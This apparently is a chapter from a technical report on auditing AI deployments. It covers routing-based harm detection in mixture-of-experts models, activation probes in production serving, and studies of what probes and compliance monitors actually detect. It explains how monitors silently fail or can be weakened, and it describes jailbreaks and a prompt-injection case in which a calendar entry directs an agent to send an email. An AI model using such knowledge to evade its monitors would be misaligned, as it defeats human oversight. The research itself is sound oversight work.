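The coarse signals can help separate training from inference, but a verifier may also want to know what kinds of requests a model received. RouteScan, which Lv and colleagues built for mixture-of-experts models, estimates whether a request is harmful from how its tokens spread across the experts.

RouteScan uses GPU thread counts to measure how many tokens each expert processes. To run an expert, the GPU launches a program made up of threads, which are small units of work that run in parallel. An expert with more tokens to process gets more threads. RouteScan records each expert's threads with a profiling tool during prefill and adds them up over the whole prompt. Lv and colleagues checked these counts against the software's record of how many tokens went to each expert. Across 4,923 expert calls in the OLMoE model, the two measurements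 fell on a straight line.

If $n_e$ is the load on expert $e$ in one layer, RouteScan first converts it to a share of the layer's total and then calculates the entropy $H$, which measures how evenly the work is spread:

$$p_e = \frac{n_e}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_e p_e \ln p_e.$$

It adds four summary figures for each layer. Activation coverage is the share of experts that received any work, and effective activation rate is $e^H$ divided by the number of experts. Coverage gap is activation coverage minus effective activation rate. Coverage concentration is one minus the ratio of effective activation rate to activation coverage.

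Take a layer with eight experts in which each token goes to one expert, and a 100-token prompt that produces loads of 60, 20, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Four experts are active, so the activation coverage is 4/8, or 0.5. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.089,$$

which gives an effective count of $e^{1.089} \approx 2.97$ experts and an effective activation rate of about 0.37. The coverage gap is about $0.50 - 0.37 = 0.13$, and the concentration is about 0.26. If the same four experts had received 25 tokens each, the effective count would have been exactly four, and both the gap and the concentration would have been zero.

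RouteScan combines the shares and the summaries from every layer. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers of 32 experts, this makes $24 \times (32 + 4) = 864$ numbers per request. None of them measures harm directly, so they are useful only if tokens from harmful prompts tend to go to different experts than tokens from harmless prompts.

The system then selects from these numbers, giving priority to those that separate harmful from harmless prompts, do so in the same direction in every training dataset, and don't depend mainly on a few borderline cases. A linear detector (logistic regression) computes a weighted sum of the selected numbers. A final step converts this sum to a risk score between 0 and 1, and RouteScan flags requests that score above 0.5.

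### How well it works on unfamiliar requests

Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan with four small open models (DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b) on two workstation GPUs, the RTX A6000 and RTX 5880. To make harmless examples, they took harmful prompts and replaced the malicious words while keeping the rest of the sentence. In each round they held back one dataset, trained on the others, and used the held-back one only for testing. The table gives the range across the eight combinations of model and GPU:

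| Held-back dataset | AUROC | Accuracy at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.964–0.999 | 92.5–98.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.967–0.986 | 89.8–95.5% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.919–0.982 | 84.6–92.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.981–0.993 | 88.8–94.5% |

AUROC is high throughout, but accuracy at the fixed threshold is less consistent. RouteScan had an AUROC of 0.987 on HarmBench with DeepSeek on the A6000, yet it misclassified about one prompt in nine. This can happen when all the scores in a new dataset shift up or down. If four harmful prompts score 0.7, 0.6, 0.48 and 0.45 and four harmless ones score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC is 1 because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. But a threshold of 0.5 misses two harmful prompts.

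A second test used jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safety training. The training data included jailbreaks from one method, AutoDAN, and the test used two others, PAIR and CodeChameleon. The test covered only Qwen and DeepSeek. The lowest AUROC for the unfamiliar methods was 0.954, for DeepSeek on the A6000 with PAIR jailbreaks based on StrongREJECT, where accuracy was 84.7%. Accuracy was 97.1% when the PAIR jailbreaks were based on AdvBench instead.

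The choice of harmless prompts limits what both tests can show. Because the harmful and harmless versions share a sentence structure, the detector can't succeed just by recognising a style of question. But it might still be responding to alarming words, and the tests don't show how it would treat a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's question about removing malware. In the jailbreak test, only the harmful prompts had been reworded, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise elaborate rewording. The test sets also contained a far larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic would.

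### How much the routing data reveals about users

RouteScan is meant to let a regulator audit requests without reading them. To test whether the requests stay private, Lv and colleagues created medical prompts from synthetic clinical notes and tried to recover the prompts' contents from the telemetry.

They first trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the expert loads. It produced plausible medical language but didn't exactly recover any name, ID number, date, age, clinical value or condition. A language model reviewed 54 of the reconstructions for paraphrased leaks and found none.

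They then tried to infer broader attributes. A classifier seemed to recognise high-severity cases, with an AUROC of 0.765, but this dropped to 0.448 on types of scenario missing from its training data. It had probably learned the templates behind the prompts. Results for whether a case was acute or recent showed the same pattern. Cancer remained detectable in unfamiliar scenarios, with an AUROC of 0.746. When the classifier was most confident that a prompt concerned cancer, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 31% for a random guess. This reveals some information about a sensitive subject, though not enough to diagnose anyone.

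These results depend on loads summed over the whole prompt. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, used a more detailed record of the four experts used for each token in each layer of gpt-oss-20b. After training on 100 million tokens, their decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in unseen 32-token passages.

A rough calculation shows why this is possible. There are $\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$ ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits of information, and the choices in 24 layers can carry up to about 363. The real total is lower because the choices are far from random and different layers carry some of the same information. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that it is at most 206 bits, while picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18.

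Adding up the loads removes the order of the tokens and mixes their routing together. This protects short prompts less, and the total for a one-token prompt is that token's record. A provider that exports these totals should probably leave out very short prompts. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that providers protect token-by-token routing logs as carefully as the text itself, so a regulator shouldn't treat such logs as a private alternative to reading prompts.

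### What the score can support as evidence

RouteScan measures only prefill, the phase in which the model processes the prompt. A high score means that a request resembled the harmful ones in the training data, but the model may have refused it. An innocent-looking prompt can also lead to a harmful answer, which a prefill measurement doesn't cover. The scores could therefore support a claim about the requests a provider received, but showing that its model didn't help anyone do harm would require evidence about the answers.

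Shared batches are a more practical problem, because Lv and colleagues measured requests individually and report no test with batched traffic. Suppose the prompt in the worked example shared a batch with another 100-token prompt that sent 25 tokens to each of the other four experts. The hardware would record loads of 60, 20, 10, 10, 25, 25, 25 and 25. All eight experts would be active, with an effective count of about 6.9, which describes neither prompt. Tokens from answers still being generated would obscure the record further.

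Running the audited requests one at a time would avoid this but waste capacity. The serving software could instead separate the loads by request, but it would then have to handle the token-by-token record, which can reveal the text. The provider would have to delete or protect that record after computing the totals.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation, since the provider runs the profiler, chooses which requests to include and sends the results. An outside probe would reduce that dependence, but Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could only sort work into training, inference and everything else. The regulator would need labelled examples from the same model on the same type of GPU, and would have to recheck the detector whenever the provider changed either one.

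## Recording activations while a model serves users

Providers can also run probes on a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on using probes to catch misuse in production. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

Storing the activations themselves takes a lot of space. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each. At two bytes per number, each token produces 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 kilobytes. A conversation of 1,000 tokens would fill 262 megabytes, while its text takes up a few kilobytes. So a provider will usually keep the probe's score and discard the activations. This also protects users' privacy, since their words shape the activations. But nobody can score a discarded activation again, so the provider has to record exactly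 which activations the probe read.

### What to specify before capture

A log entry that gives a deception probe's score as 0.31 is almost useless without five other facts.

A probe's accuracy can depend on the layer it reads. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained probes to judge whether film reviews were positive. Probes reading the end of the prompt were right about 75% of the time in the third layer and about 90% of the time from the middle of the model onwards. A provider could therefore weaken a probe by moving it to an earlier layer, without changing the probe's name.

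The log also needs to record which tensor, or array of numbers, the software copied. Within one layer, that could be the residual stream, the attention block's output or the MLP block's output. All three have the same width, so a probe trained on one will still return a score when applied to another.

The token positions a probe reads determine which part of the exchange its score describes. A probe on the last prompt token measures the model's state before it answers, while a probe on the generated tokens measures its state as it answers. Some software can skip tokens to save time, but a provider that scored only every second token shouldn't claim to have checked the whole answer.

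A standard probe is tied to one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, note that updating the model can degrade a probe even if the probe hasn't changed. The log should therefore include hashes of both the probe and the model's weights.

A score becomes an alarm only when it crosses a threshold. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set thresholds for their probe so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. With the same thresholds, it flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. A verifier needs to know the threshold and what data the provider used to set it. If the verifier also had the scores, it could try a different threshold.

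### Matching activations to requests

Undercurrent, the open-source library that Khatri released in November 2026, reads most of these settings from a short configuration file. Its example code for training probes saves the layer, tensor and position with each probe and uses them to set up the deployed version, which removes one chance of a copying mistake.

The library finds each request's rows in the shared batch using the scheduler's order of requests, the number of tokens the engine has already processed for each request, and the number it will process in the current step. In the earlier example, the engine processes Ben's eight-token prompt in two parts. When the second part runs, the engine has already processed five tokens, so Ben's three rows hold positions 5, 6 and 7, counting from zero, and position 7 is the end of the prompt. A monitor that took Ben's last row in the first step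 would have read position 4 and scored an unfinished prompt. Undercurrent raises an error if it finds a request it has no record of.

### Probes that can stop an answer and probes that only observe

Undercurrent can run a probe inline or asynchronously. When a probe runs inline, generation waits for its result, and the probe can stop the request. When it runs asynchronously, the software queues each activation for a separate worker to score while the model keeps generating. An asynchronous probe can support a claim that the provider monitored an answer, but the user may have read the answer before the probe raises an alarm.

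Even an inline probe doesn't stop vLLM instantly. The engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so it usually generates at least one more token. Alfano and colleagues' system therefore holds back each token until the probe has scored it.

Khatri estimates the delay that inline probes add to each decode step as

$$\Delta \approx \sum_e m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e}),$$

where $m_e$ is the number of activations that probe $e$ reads in the step, $t_c$ is the time to capture one and $t_{p,e}$ is the time to score it. Suppose capture takes 0.05 milliseconds. One probe reads four layers and needs 0.15 milliseconds for each, and another reads one layer and needs 0.45. The delay is

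$$4 \times (0.05 + 0.15) + 1 \times (0.05 + 0.45) = 1.3 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

If a step normally takes 20 milliseconds, scoring one request adds 1.3 milliseconds, or 6.5%, and a 500-token answer takes 0.65 seconds longer. If 30 monitored requests share the batch and the software scores them one after another, the delay grows to 39 milliseconds and each step takes almost three times as long.

Khatri's own measurements come from GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, running on a laptop processor. Speed stayed within 7% of normal in every set-up, but it varied by about 5% between runs anyway, so the test couldn't detect a slowdown. When timed directly, eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. The same work would take up a larger share of a GPU's much shorter steps, but Khatri reports no GPU timings.

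Undercurrent also needs more work before it can run in a large commercial service. Its vLLM support is experimental, covers one minor version of the engine, and has been validated only with a single model worker. The operator has to turn off CUDA graphs, an optimisation that replays a prepared sequence of GPU operations, because the replay bypasses Undercurrent's hooks (the code that copies activations).

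### How the record can lose data unnoticed

An asynchronous probe that can't keep up eventually fills its queue. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long as a decode step. When the software discarded the oldest activations, the probe scored 479 of 1,008. When the software made generation wait instead, the probe scored all 1,008, but throughput fell by 53%. A log from the first run could show no alarms even though the probe had scored less than half of what the provider meant to check. Discarding the newest activations loses a similar number, mostly from later in the answer, where a harmful passage might be. Undercurrent counts these losses, and a verifier should ask for the counts.

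Inline probes can time out. The operator decides in advance whether the software then stops the request or lets it continue unchecked. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent removes the probe's time limit and logs a warning, so the same probe can run with and without a time limit on the same day. The log should list timeouts separately from passes, because a probe that times out produces no result.

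Capturing the wrong tensor is harder to notice. To save time, vLLM's Llama-type layers delay an addition and return two tensors whose sum is the residual stream. A simple hook that takes only the first tensor gets the MLP block's output. This vector has the right length and the probe returns a normal-looking score, but the error is about as large as the residual stream. Undercurrent adds the two tensors, as does the steering software in *VERS* (2026). Khatri checks this by running the same tiny models in vLLM and a second engine, and requires the captured values to agree to within 0.1%. A provider could run the same comparison on its deployed model and give the verifier the result.

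A probe may also read nothing. Starting vLLM with its ordinary server command loads Undercurrent's extension but doesn't capture any activations. A probe set to read the last generated token never runs during streaming, because the software can't identify that token in advance. In both cases the log contains no alarms. A verifier can catch this by comparing the number of scores with the number expected. For example, if a probe reads three layers at every token of a 500-token answer, the log should contain 1,500 scores or the reason any are missing. A verifier can also send a known harmful prompt through the live service and check that the probe flags it, much as a known training run exposed Kimpson's broken power monitor.

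### What recording costs on a busy service

Copying activations out of the GPU can greatly delay responses if the model has to wait for the copy to finish. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that can save or alter a model's internal states. When Yu and colleagues used it to extract every layer's hidden states, the wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, even at one request per second.

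Yu and colleagues' tool, DMI-Lib, copies activations to a reserved area of the GPU's memory, and a background process moves them out while the model keeps running. It also works with CUDA graphs. With seven capture points per layer, it slowed offline jobs by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34% to 60% for standard hooks.

The connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer still limits how much DMI-Lib can export. In a stress test with 325 capture points, capture added 692% to the running time. Dropping some requests from the record reduced this to 56%. The operator can choose which requests to keep, for example by how their prompts begin, so a verifier shouldn't treat the recorded requests as a random sample. Capture can also change what the model computes. In one small model, copying the query and key vectors used in attention slightly altered the output, although most other capture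 points left it identical.

GateWatch, a system that Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, built for vLLM, avoids exporting activations by evaluating its probes on the GPU. The published costs come from very different tests:

| System | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undercurrent | Eight inline probes, GPT-2 on a laptop | 2.7% of each decode step |
| DMI-Lib | Hidden states from every layer, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | About 6% on average under moderate live traffic |
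| GateWatch | 1,000 probes across all layers and tokens, a 9-billion-parameter model | 2–3% of throughput |
| Alfano and colleagues' probe | One probe with tokens held until scored, a 501-billion-parameter model | 4.8% of throughput, or 0.6% with an extra GPU |

The 0.6% figure doesn't account for the extra GPU. The service uses five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU falls by about a fifth. GateWatch's low overhead is for probes that store only yes-or-no results. Most of the 1,000 probes were synthetic copies made to test speed, so that number isn't evidence about accuracy.

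### Trading accuracy for a rule people can read

GateWatch uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often describe these features in words, whereas an ordinary probe's decision depends on thousands of weights with no obvious meaning. GateWatch records whether a feature was active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice, then combines a few of these results with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. One rule sorts support tickets between IT and human resources using an OR of two features, one of which responds to text about employment discrimination.

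Across 24 classification tasks, GateWatch's small rules averaged 3.8 features and 80.5% accuracy. A probe with access to all 16,384 features of one autoencoder scored 81.7%, and the best ordinary activation probes scored 83.8%. But GateWatch had access to every layer and token, while the other probes used only the last token at layer 20. When restricted to that token and layer, GateWatch's accuracy fell to 74.0%. GateWatch beat the 16,384-feature probe by an average of 2.6 points on tasks such as spotting spam, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks that depend on relationships, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

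The readable rules can help an auditor spot a bad probe. GateWatch's rule for whether a sentence is grammatical was right 80% of the time, yet two of its three features respond to legal terms and to financial or scientific results. An auditor who saw this would have good reason to test the rule on everyday conversation. But the feature descriptions are machine-generated and sometimes wrong, and even a clear rule needs separate tests of whether it detects the property it is labeled with.

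### Do scores survive a change in serving conditions?

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text when the batch size changes, because GPU programs often add numbers in a different order. The order can change the result because computers round as they add. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

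Khatri's *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, from September 2026, tested whether this affects probes. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats: 32-bit, float16 and bfloat16. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, each under one configuration, then tested them under the others. To see how often individual verdicts changed, Khatri also ran the same probe on the activations from two runs. The table shows the results when only the batch size differed:

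| Number format | Last prompt token | 20th generated token | 20th generated token, where the text matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| float16 | 0.018% | 0.63% | 0.04% |
| bfloat16 | 0.14% | 3.6% | 0.28% |

The verdicts changed more often during generation mainly because the probes were reading different text. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks, and the two answers then diverge. In bfloat16, the text differed in 25.8% of cases, and 13.2% of the verdicts in those cases changed. This accounts for most of the total:

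$$0.258 \times 13.2\% + 0.742 \times 0.28\% \approx 3.6\%.$$

Across all the comparisons at the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but average accuracy differed by only 0.31 percentage points because almost equal numbers of verdicts became correct and incorrect.

A verifier who rescores 10,000 prompts in bfloat16 should therefore tolerate about 14 changed verdicts from batch size alone. For probes that read answers, the verifier should feed the recorded tokens back through the model instead of generating a new answer. Based on Khatri's tests, this would cut the expected number of changed verdicts from about 360 to about 28. Spanioli and David found a similar rate, 14 differences in 7,014, when they compared GateWatch's verdicts inside vLLM with those of a reference version.

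The recorded scores help distinguish rounding differences from more serious discrepancies. With a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.502 to 0.498 is probably harmless even though it reverses the verdict. A change from 0.9 to 0.1 on the same text suggests that the scores came from different models, probes or tensors.

The verifier should also specify the number format. Gemma-3-4B failed completely in float16 because some activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and 80% of the stored tensors became invalid. In standard computer arithmetic, testing whether an invalid value exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a monitor that doesn't check for invalid values would miss this failure and record no alarm.

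These tolerances are a starting point, because busy services use larger and less regular batches than Khatri's, and spam and film reviews are fairly easy to classify. Safety probes often have to classify borderline cases at strict thresholds, where rounding could change more classifications. A provider should therefore measure how often this happens with its own probe under its own serving conditions.

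## Testing what an internal signal says about the computation

A provider may not know what its probe's scores mean even after it has ruled out capture errors, matched every activation to the right request and reproduced the scores. Suppose a probe for deception gives an answer a score of 0.9. That might mean the activations contain information related to deception, that the probe recognises deception in ordinary traffic, that the information helped to produce the answer, or that the model is about to deceive someone. These are separate findings, and each needs its own test with a matched control, which is a comparison that differs only in the thing being tested.

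| Finding | Test | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property | Train the probe on some labelled examples and score others from the same source | A classifier that reads only the text |
| The signal tracks the property on new data | Hold back a whole dataset, task or type of attack | The same text classifier on the same held-back data |
| The model uses the signal | Change the signal while the model runs and see whether the output changes | Equivalent changes in random directions |
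| The signal predicts behaviour | Record the score before the model acts and compare it with the action | Cases in which the model faced the same situation but acted differently |

### Reading a property from activations

A probe can be very simple. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built one from pairs of texts, in which one text describes conduct that complies with a rule and the other describes a violation. They averaged the model's activations over each group, and the line from one average to the other gave a direction, $\hat d$. The score of a new text $x$ is how far its activation $a(x)$ lies along that direction:

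$$s(x) = a(x)\cdot\hat d, \qquad \hat d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{comply}}-\bar a_{\text{violate}}}{\lVert \bar a_{\text{comply}}-\bar a_{\text{violate}}\rVert}.$$

If each activation had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for compliant texts and (1, 1) for violating texts. The direction would then be (1, 0). A text with the activation (2.6, 5) would score 2.6, closer to the compliant average of 3 than to the violating average of 1.

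On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, so it had clearly decoded something that correlates with violations. But a classifier based on word counts scored 0.896, and a direction trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones scored 0.914, perhaps because descriptions of violations sound negative. RouteScan may likewise respond to alarming words. Sadhu and colleagues' probe clearly beat the best simple method in 11 of the 20 areas, one fewer than the minimum they had set in advance.

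The probe did worse on datasets it had not trained on. Across eleven datasets on regulation and safety, its average AUROC was 0.849 when it could train on the same dataset and 0.728 when it trained only on the other ten. The word-count classifier also averaged 0.728. When all the regulatory data or all the safety data was held out, the probe performed at about chance. Thresholds transferred even less well, and a threshold set on other domains gave false positive rates of 77% to 94%. A provider that moves a probe to a new kind of traffic should therefore test both its ranking and its threshold there.

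### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

An activation can carry information that has no effect on the answer. If a model is solving an arithmetic problem written in French, a probe can probably detect the language from the activations, but the numerical result doesn't depend on the language.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for evidence of use in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They fed the model its own written reasoning and trained three probes to estimate whether the reasoning identified a vulnerability, whether it traced how data moved through the program, and whether it assessed if an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.98.

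Classifiers given only the text performed about as well as the probes. The probes' advantage over them was also no greater for the model's own reasoning than for a larger model's. Because the reasoning was part of the input, the probes may have detected the content of the text rather than how the model reached its answer.

So Li and colleagues changed the activations directly. Let $m$ be the average score along the vulnerability probe's direction over other cases. While the model ran, they replaced each activation $a$ with

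$$a' = a + (m - a\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,$$

which sets the score to its average and leaves the rest of the activation alone. In the two-number example, if $m = 2$, the activation (2.6, 5) becomes (2, 5).

The intervention changed the model's verdict on the code in 15 of 59 cases. Two runs without any intervention gave identical text, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the changes. But intervening along five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, which suggests that many of the 15 changes came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. The difference from the random directions was borderline (p = 0.051). The intervention also removed the description of a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 responses that had contained one (p = 0.034). These results are modest evidence that the model uses the information, which the probe's AUROC alone could not show.

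Other attempts to change a model's behaviour through a probe's direction have failed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not correct the errors in any of seven models. The models may still use the information the probe detects, since it may also lie along other directions. But a provider shouldn't assume it can use a signal to control a model just because it can read that signal.

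### Lingtai's named concepts

Labelled examples take work to collect, and they can impose a structure that the probe then appears to discover. In *Lingtai* (October 2026), Chen tried to avoid both problems by comparing activations with a fixed list of named concepts.

Software first extracts common terms from a collection of code or maths problems and groups terms that often occur together. This produced 161 concepts for code and most of the 1,552 for maths, to which Chen added 55 basic numbers and operations. The model then reads each concept's name, and its activation at the last token of the name becomes the concept's anchor, $c_i$. As the model works on a problem, Lingtai compares the activation at each token, $h_t$, with every anchor:

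$$k_t[i] = e^{-(2-2\cos(h_t,\,c_i))}.$$

When the activation and the anchor point in the same direction, the cosine and the similarity are both 1. Lingtai's main signal, concept activity, is the variance of the similarities across all concepts. If the cosines with three anchors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the similarities are 0.82, 0.37 and 0.37, and the variance is about 0.045. If all three cosines are 0.5, the variance is zero.

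Chen tested whether this activity tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. For each problem, Chen split the tokens into a high-activity half and a low-activity half, then divided the high-activity half's average entropy by the low-activity half's. As a control, Chen repeated the calculation with random anchors.

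| Problems | Model | Problems on which Lingtai beat random anchors | Correlation with entropy, by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47 of 50 | 0.297 |
| MBPP (code) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47 of 50 | 0.236 |
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40 of 50 | 0.235 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Phi-2 | 50 of 50 | 0.443 |

For HumanEval with the 7B model, the ratio was typically about 2.4 times as large as with random anchors. The association remained after Chen controlled for differences between problems and for token position. On the maths problems, the association was about equally strong in correct and incorrect answers.

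Lingtai does track uncertainty, but its named concepts add little to the measurement. The variance of the raw activations, which doesn't use the concepts, correlated more strongly with entropy than Lingtai's measure did (0.384 against 0.297 for HumanEval with the 7B model). Nearly all the concepts were also active at once and to a similar degree, with an effective number of about 160 out of 161 on MBPP. Some of the names, such as "license import lightning", mean little to a reader, and high activity on that concept wouldn't show that the computation had anything to do with licences.

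The relationship also changes with the task. Uncertainty rose steadily with activity on HumanEval, and slowly at first and then steeply on GSM8K. On MBPP it was highest when activity was either very low or very high. The same activity reading can therefore indicate different levels of uncertainty on different tasks. A provider that records token probabilities can calculate the entropy directly, without Lingtai.

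### Recognising a repeated run

Chen also tested whether the sequence of concept readings could identify a particular run in an archive of 402 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. When Chen replayed a recorded run token by token, the readings identified the right entry 99.3% of the time. After Chen replaced 128 tokens, about a quarter of a typical answer, the readings still identified it 74% to 77% of the time.

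When the model answered the same prompt again, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, the new readings matched the archived run for that prompt in only 8.5% of cases in one trial and 7.4% in another. With a reworded prompt, the figure was 3.3%, or one case in 30.

Chen repeated only 94 of the prompts, and their answers were shorter than most. But on those same prompts, the readings still matched 60% to 75% of the time when 32 tokens (again about a quarter) were replaced. The readings therefore identify one sequence of tokens, not the prompt that produced it. They could help a verifier check a replay of recorded text, but a mismatch with a fresh answer wouldn't show that the provider had changed the model or the prompt.

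### What the matched audit removed

An earlier analysis had suggested that Lingtai could detect a wrong answer before the model wrote it, with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.84. F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The analysis compared tokens from successful answers with the token where a failed answer first departed from the reference solution, but it did not match the tokens by position.

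In the runs that Chen later audited, 84% of the failed answers departed from the reference at the first token. The detector may therefore have done well just by recognising the start of an answer. The earlier analysis also counted tokens from the same answer as independent evidence.

The matched audit used 163 HumanEval runs, 83 failed and 80 successful. Chen gave each successful run a comparison point, choosing positions to match the distribution of departures in the failed runs. Concept activity then had an AUROC of 0.619 at the end of the prompt, 0.604 just before the departure and 0.494, about chance, at the departure. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.642.

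Chen found no evidence that concept activity gives a stable signal of correctness. The audit covered one small model and one summary number, so other features of the activations might still carry such a signal. But a provider couldn't use Lingtai's activity readings to support a claim that its model's answers are right.

### Whether a compliance verdict depends on the rule

Position gave the naive Lingtai analysis a shortcut, and compliance monitors can find a shortcut in the case they are judging. If a description sounds like wrongdoing, a monitor can flag it without taking any account of the rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested for this in August 2026 by retraining their probe with the rule missing, shuffled or replaced:

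| Text that the probe scores | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 |
| Case with the rule's words shuffled | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no case | 0.563 |

They call this failure rule blindness. It could partly reflect the benchmark, since some conduct would break almost any relevant rule. They therefore built a second benchmark of 200 groups, in each of which two rules and two cases combine to make four questions. A group might look like this:

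| | Rule: keep records for at most 90 days | Rule: keep records for at least 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Company deleted its records after 400 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Company deleted its records after 30 days | Compliant | Violation |

Neither the rule nor the case predicts the answer by itself. A detector that ignores the rule will give the same output across each row, so it cannot get all four questions right. Random guessing would get all four right in $0.5^4$, or 6.25%, of groups.

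| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 0.500 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG-4B | 0.535 | 1% |
| Best probe retrained on this benchmark | 0.670 | 11% |
| Language model giving a one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are general safety filters with fixed categories and no input for a custom rule, so their results are unsurprising. LPG-4B's result is more worrying because its designers built it to apply a written policy. In a separate test, it cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time. Yet when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct, its verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases. A log that listed the cited clause beside each verdict would misleadingly look like good evidence that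 the filter had applied the rule.

The step-by-step result comes from a sample of 40 groups and a single prompt, and the model used more computation than for a one-token verdict. The result shows that the benchmark is solvable, but not that solving it requires written reasoning.

A verifier could ask a provider to run its own monitor on cases like these, reversing the rule while keeping the facts the same. If the verdicts don't change, the monitor's record may still show that the provider screened for conduct resembling a violation, but it can't show that the provider checked compliance with a particular law.

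### Exposure to a malicious instruction and the unsafe action

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions an attacker planted, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent may follow or ignore them. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) tested whether probes can distinguish exposure to such an instruction from commitment, where the agent goes on to take the unsafe action.

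In one test, a user asks for the date of their next yoga class, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to send an email first. Sinha used 280 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for these attacks, with the Qwen2.5-7B model. 40 cases had no planted instruction, in 99 the model saw one but didn't follow it, and in 141 the model's next action was unsafe. The probe read the activations at two steps before that action.

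A probe that Sinha trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others flagged every unsafe case in advance. But it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model ignored the instruction and 18 of the 40 clean ones, a false positive rate of 117/139, or 84%. The probe ranked exposed cases above clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC for predicting an unsafe action among the exposed cases was only 0.672.

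Sinha then trained probes only on cases with a planted instruction, so they couldn't rely on detecting whether one was present. The same type of probe improved to 0.763, and a stronger type reached 0.853. The activations did contain information about what the model would do, but the original training had mostly taught the probe to detect the attack.

The visible text contained similar information. A text classifier trained on the same cases scored 0.855. When Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both training and testing, the stronger probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. Asking Qwen to predict its own behaviour worked much less well, with an AUROC of 0.615.

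The same training method gave different results on other models:

| Model | Original probe: exposure | Original probe: unsafe action | Retrained probe: unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

On Mistral, the original probe tended to rank exposed cases below clean ones. A provider therefore can't assume that a probe with the same name and training method detects the same thing in a new model.

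If a provider claims that a probe predicts unsafe actions, a verifier should ask for its AUROC among exposed cases alone. Sinha's figures come from single actions on a benchmark and from attackers who weren't trying to get past the probe. Live agents may behave differently, and an attacker who knows about a probe may find ways to evade it.

### Treating visible reasoning as one more signal

Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, but it needs the same kinds of tests. In a November 2026 study, Li and colleagues distinguish the reasoning's faithfulness to the model's computation from its monitorability, which is whether a monitor reading the text can detect the behaviour of interest.

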